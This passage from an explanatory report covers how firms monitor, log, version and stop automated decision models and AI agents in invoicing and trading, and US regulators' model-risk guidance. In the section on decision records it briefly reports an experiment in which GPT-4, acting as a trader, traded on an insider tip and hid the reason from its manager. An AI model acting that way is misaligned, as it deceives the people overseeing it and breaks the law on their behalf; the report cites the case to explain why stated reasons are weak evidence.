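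Recording the model's name may not be enough to identify the version used. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) notes that the name returned for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini is an alias that doesn't fix the underlying weights. Where a vendor offers numbered versions, a firm should request one and store the number with each decision. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), for example, specifies jev-1.14.0.

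The firm can also look for unannounced changes by sending the same 300 old invoices to the model every day, which costs about 2.5 cents a day at Jev's price. Individual probabilities vary a little between calls, but if that noise is independent, the average over 300 invoices should normally move by only about 0.001. A jump of 0.01 would then be a clear sign that something has changed. The firm should first run the set for a week or two to see how much the average moves when nothing is wrong.

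A new version needs a trial before it replaces the old one. Saeed and colleagues look at the cases where exactly one version is right, and accept an update only if the new version is right in significantly more of them. If it is right in 14 of 20 such cases, the update passes, because chance alone would do as well about 6% of the time and their limit is 10%. If it is right in only 12, chance would do as well 25% of the time, so they keep the old version. They also reject an update that lowers accuracy on earlier kinds of data by more than five points. That limit would be far too lenient for the manufacturer, because accuracy could drop from 98% to 93%. On the larger of two models, their cautious method left accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than simpler ways of updating did.

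### Different probabilities for the same question

Three studies measured how much Jev's answers and probabilities vary between identical requests: *JEV versus LLMs*, *To Jev or Not to Jev*, and *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026).

| Study | Repeats | Same answer | Identical probabilities | Average change in a probability |
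|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JEV versus LLMs* | 1,000 pairs | 98.0% | 40.7% | 0.012 |
| *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* | 1,273 questions, three runs | 98.1% | 44.6% | 0.014–0.015 |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | 50 pairs | 100% | 36% | 0.014 |

Jev's answer changed in 1.3% of cases even when *Prism-1* (2026) repeated the same question within a single request.

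Near a threshold, a pipeline that resends requests can turn this noise into a bias towards posting. If an invoice has a 30% chance of clearing the threshold on each call, and the software tries up to three times, stopping when one succeeds, it will post the invoice 66% of the time. The software should therefore store the first valid result and use it on every retry.

Averaging several calls reduces the noise but does not improve calibration. Five calls to Jev cost less than a twentieth of a cent per invoice. In *JEV versus LLMs*, however, duplicates within one run differed by 0.006 on average, half as much as repeats sent a median of 47 minutes later. Calls made together apparently share some of their error, so averaging them helps less than it would if they were independent.

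Not all decision models have this noise. In the medical test, OpenAI's service and three other models returned identical probabilities on all three runs. Despite this repeatability, OpenAI's service was only slightly more accurate than Jev, answering 89.1% of the questions correctly compared with about 88.1%.

### Replaying an agent

An AI agent's run is harder to repeat because the agent also chooses which tools to use. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on two invented office tasks: judging alerts about suspicious transactions and handling faulty data records. Each agent worked on the same case three or eight times.

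On the faulty records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. A log of decisions alone would not show these differences in tool use, which can matter. For one record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine it, but only the first also called a tool that refers the case to a person.

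The reverse also happened, with another model sometimes using the same tools in the same order but reaching different decisions. The percentages also depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, and eight runs in only 43%. The models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

The study's own logs were misleading. The software logged a temperature of zero for Claude, the setting that minimizes randomness, but never sent that setting to Anthropic. When it couldn't read an agent's decision, it filled in a default without marking it as one in the log, so some of the 84% agreement may come from these defaults. A firm should record what it actually sent and received, and mark any value that its own code supplied.

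### What to record for each decision

After a loss, a reviewer has to establish what the model knew, why the system acted and who allowed it. Ren and colleagues list five things a record needs. For the investment fund's order for 1,000 shares, they would look like this:

| Element | What the fund keeps |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The prices and news the model received, with their sources and arrival times |
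| Model version and settings | The version, the exact question, the correction formula and the threshold |
| Stated reasons and confidence | The 54% forecast, and any explanation the model gave |
| Link from order to intent | The forecast, the proposed trade, the gateway's checks and the broker's confirmation, under one reference |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed or stopped the order, and when |

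Ren and colleagues surveyed research on language-model traders in November 2026 and found no study that recorded all five of the inputs, the reasoning, the link to each order, the human approvals and the version of the rules. The most complete studies recorded three. Nof1's Alpha Arena, for example, kept the first three, and a system that separates authorization from the model kept the last three. The survey's coding is provisional, and the survey covers published research, so trading firms may keep better records privately.

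A model's stated reasons are the weakest of the five. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, usually traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. Jev gives no reasons, which leaves a gap in the record but can't mislead the reviewer.

The links matter most when one bad input affects several decisions. In a hypothetical example from the survey, a forged headline leads an agent to store the belief that a company's prospects are good. The agent buys shares two days later and again two days after that. With linked records, a reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline, then from the headline to both orders, without treating unrelated trades as suspect.

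Firms also have to keep records for as long as someone may need them. US brokers must keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or with a trail that can restore anything altered or deleted. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Ren and colleagues point out that neither rule makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts and memory. Six months would be short for the manufacturer, whose errors may surface only at the annual audit. The text of its 12,400 monthly invoices takes up only about 100 megabytes, so storage costs are no reason to delete it early.

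### Stopping

Knight Capital had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect its router. The manufacturer can avoid that by writing down its conditions for stopping while everything still works, for example:

- If the monthly audit of 300 finds 11 or more errors, clerks approve every invoice in that group.
- If the daily test set moves outside its normal range, the software stops posting until someone has identified the cause.
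- If the referral rate doubles within a day, a supervisor checks the inputs before lunch.
- If the firm pays a changed bank account that nobody confirmed by phone, all payments stop at once.

Any clerk on duty should be able to stop the pipeline, but restarting it should require two people, including one whose pay doesn't depend on the automation rate.

Stopping the pipeline leaves work half finished. Some invoices will be waiting for a probability, and clerks can take those over. Others will have gone to the ERP software without a confirmation coming back, so staff need to look up their reference numbers before resending any. The firm should hold payment on invoices posted since the last good audit and check a sample before deciding whether to reverse them. A trading kill switch similarly leaves positions that someone has to manage.

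While the pipeline is stopped, clerks have to process every invoice by hand. The manufacturer receives about 564 invoices per working day. At three minutes each, they take 28 hours, which is a day's work for nearly five clerks working six hours each. In normal operation, the pipeline refers about 51 invoices a day, which one clerk can review in under three hours. If the firm has kept only that clerk, she can process 120 invoices a day, and the backlog grows by 444 a day. The firm has 30 days to pay, so it can cope for a while by processing invoices in order of due date, but not for a month.

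Staff can also lose the skills and access they need to work without the model. A clerk who has seen only doubtful invoices for a year may not know how to enter an ordinary one, or her login may no longer allow it. The firm can check for this by running one day each quarter without the model. Each of these days costs about $3,400 and produces more than 500 labeled cases for the next calibration test, though one day's invoices may not represent the whole quarter.

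Switching to another vendor's model is faster, but the firm has to prepare for it. A probability of 0.985 from one model may correspond to 0.95 from another, so the backup needs its own tested threshold.

Before restarting the pipeline, the firm should know what went wrong and have tested the repair on the cases that failed. It also needs to check new invoices. If it checks 149 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that no more than 2% of postings are wrong. But a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test less than half the time. Checking 313 invoices and allowing up to two errors gives the same confidence, and the same model would pass 79% of the time. The firm has to choose one test beforehand, because a bad model will eventually pass if it is tested enough times.

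### What US bank regulators expect

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance doesn't cover the manufacturer or the fund, but most of the routine above would be consistent with it.

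The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and continuing to check its performance as products, clients and markets change. If performance slips, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Independent experts with the standing to force changes should challenge it. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

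The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But a footnote preserves their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Regulators could therefore still act against a bank that never compared its model's output with outcomes if the model caused serious losses.

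The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other AI models. It doesn't mention decision models. Jev writes no text and takes no actions, so it probably falls within the guidance. The status of OpenAI's Decisions API is less clear, because it gets its probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, a generative model. An agent that acts on either model's output is outside the guidance, even if the model isn't. Banks are still responsible for choosing suitable controls for anything excluded. A bank would be sensible to monitor all these systems the same way, because a wrong probability of 0.99 does the same damage whichever kind of model produced it.

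The OCC later filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI following an executive order (OCC, 2026). According to a footnote, the framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Under the framework, risk depends on what a system can do and what happens if it fails, so a simple program that can start payments may rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

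*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the framework's provisions on monitoring and stopping systems. Banks may watch for rare, very harmful events as well as average performance, and adapt their checks to models that vary between runs or that vendors keep updating. For the most consequential uses, they may document and test how they would suspend a system, fall back on another process and recover. These measures are all worded as things banks "may" do, and according to Morrison Foerster the framework creates no new expectations.

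In April the regulators also promised a request for information on how banks use AI, but they appear not to have issued it by early December. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that also operates in Britain or Canada has less room to treat generative AI as a special case. The UK's principles already apply to every model that informs business decisions, including AI, and Canada's will explicitly cover AI from May 2027.
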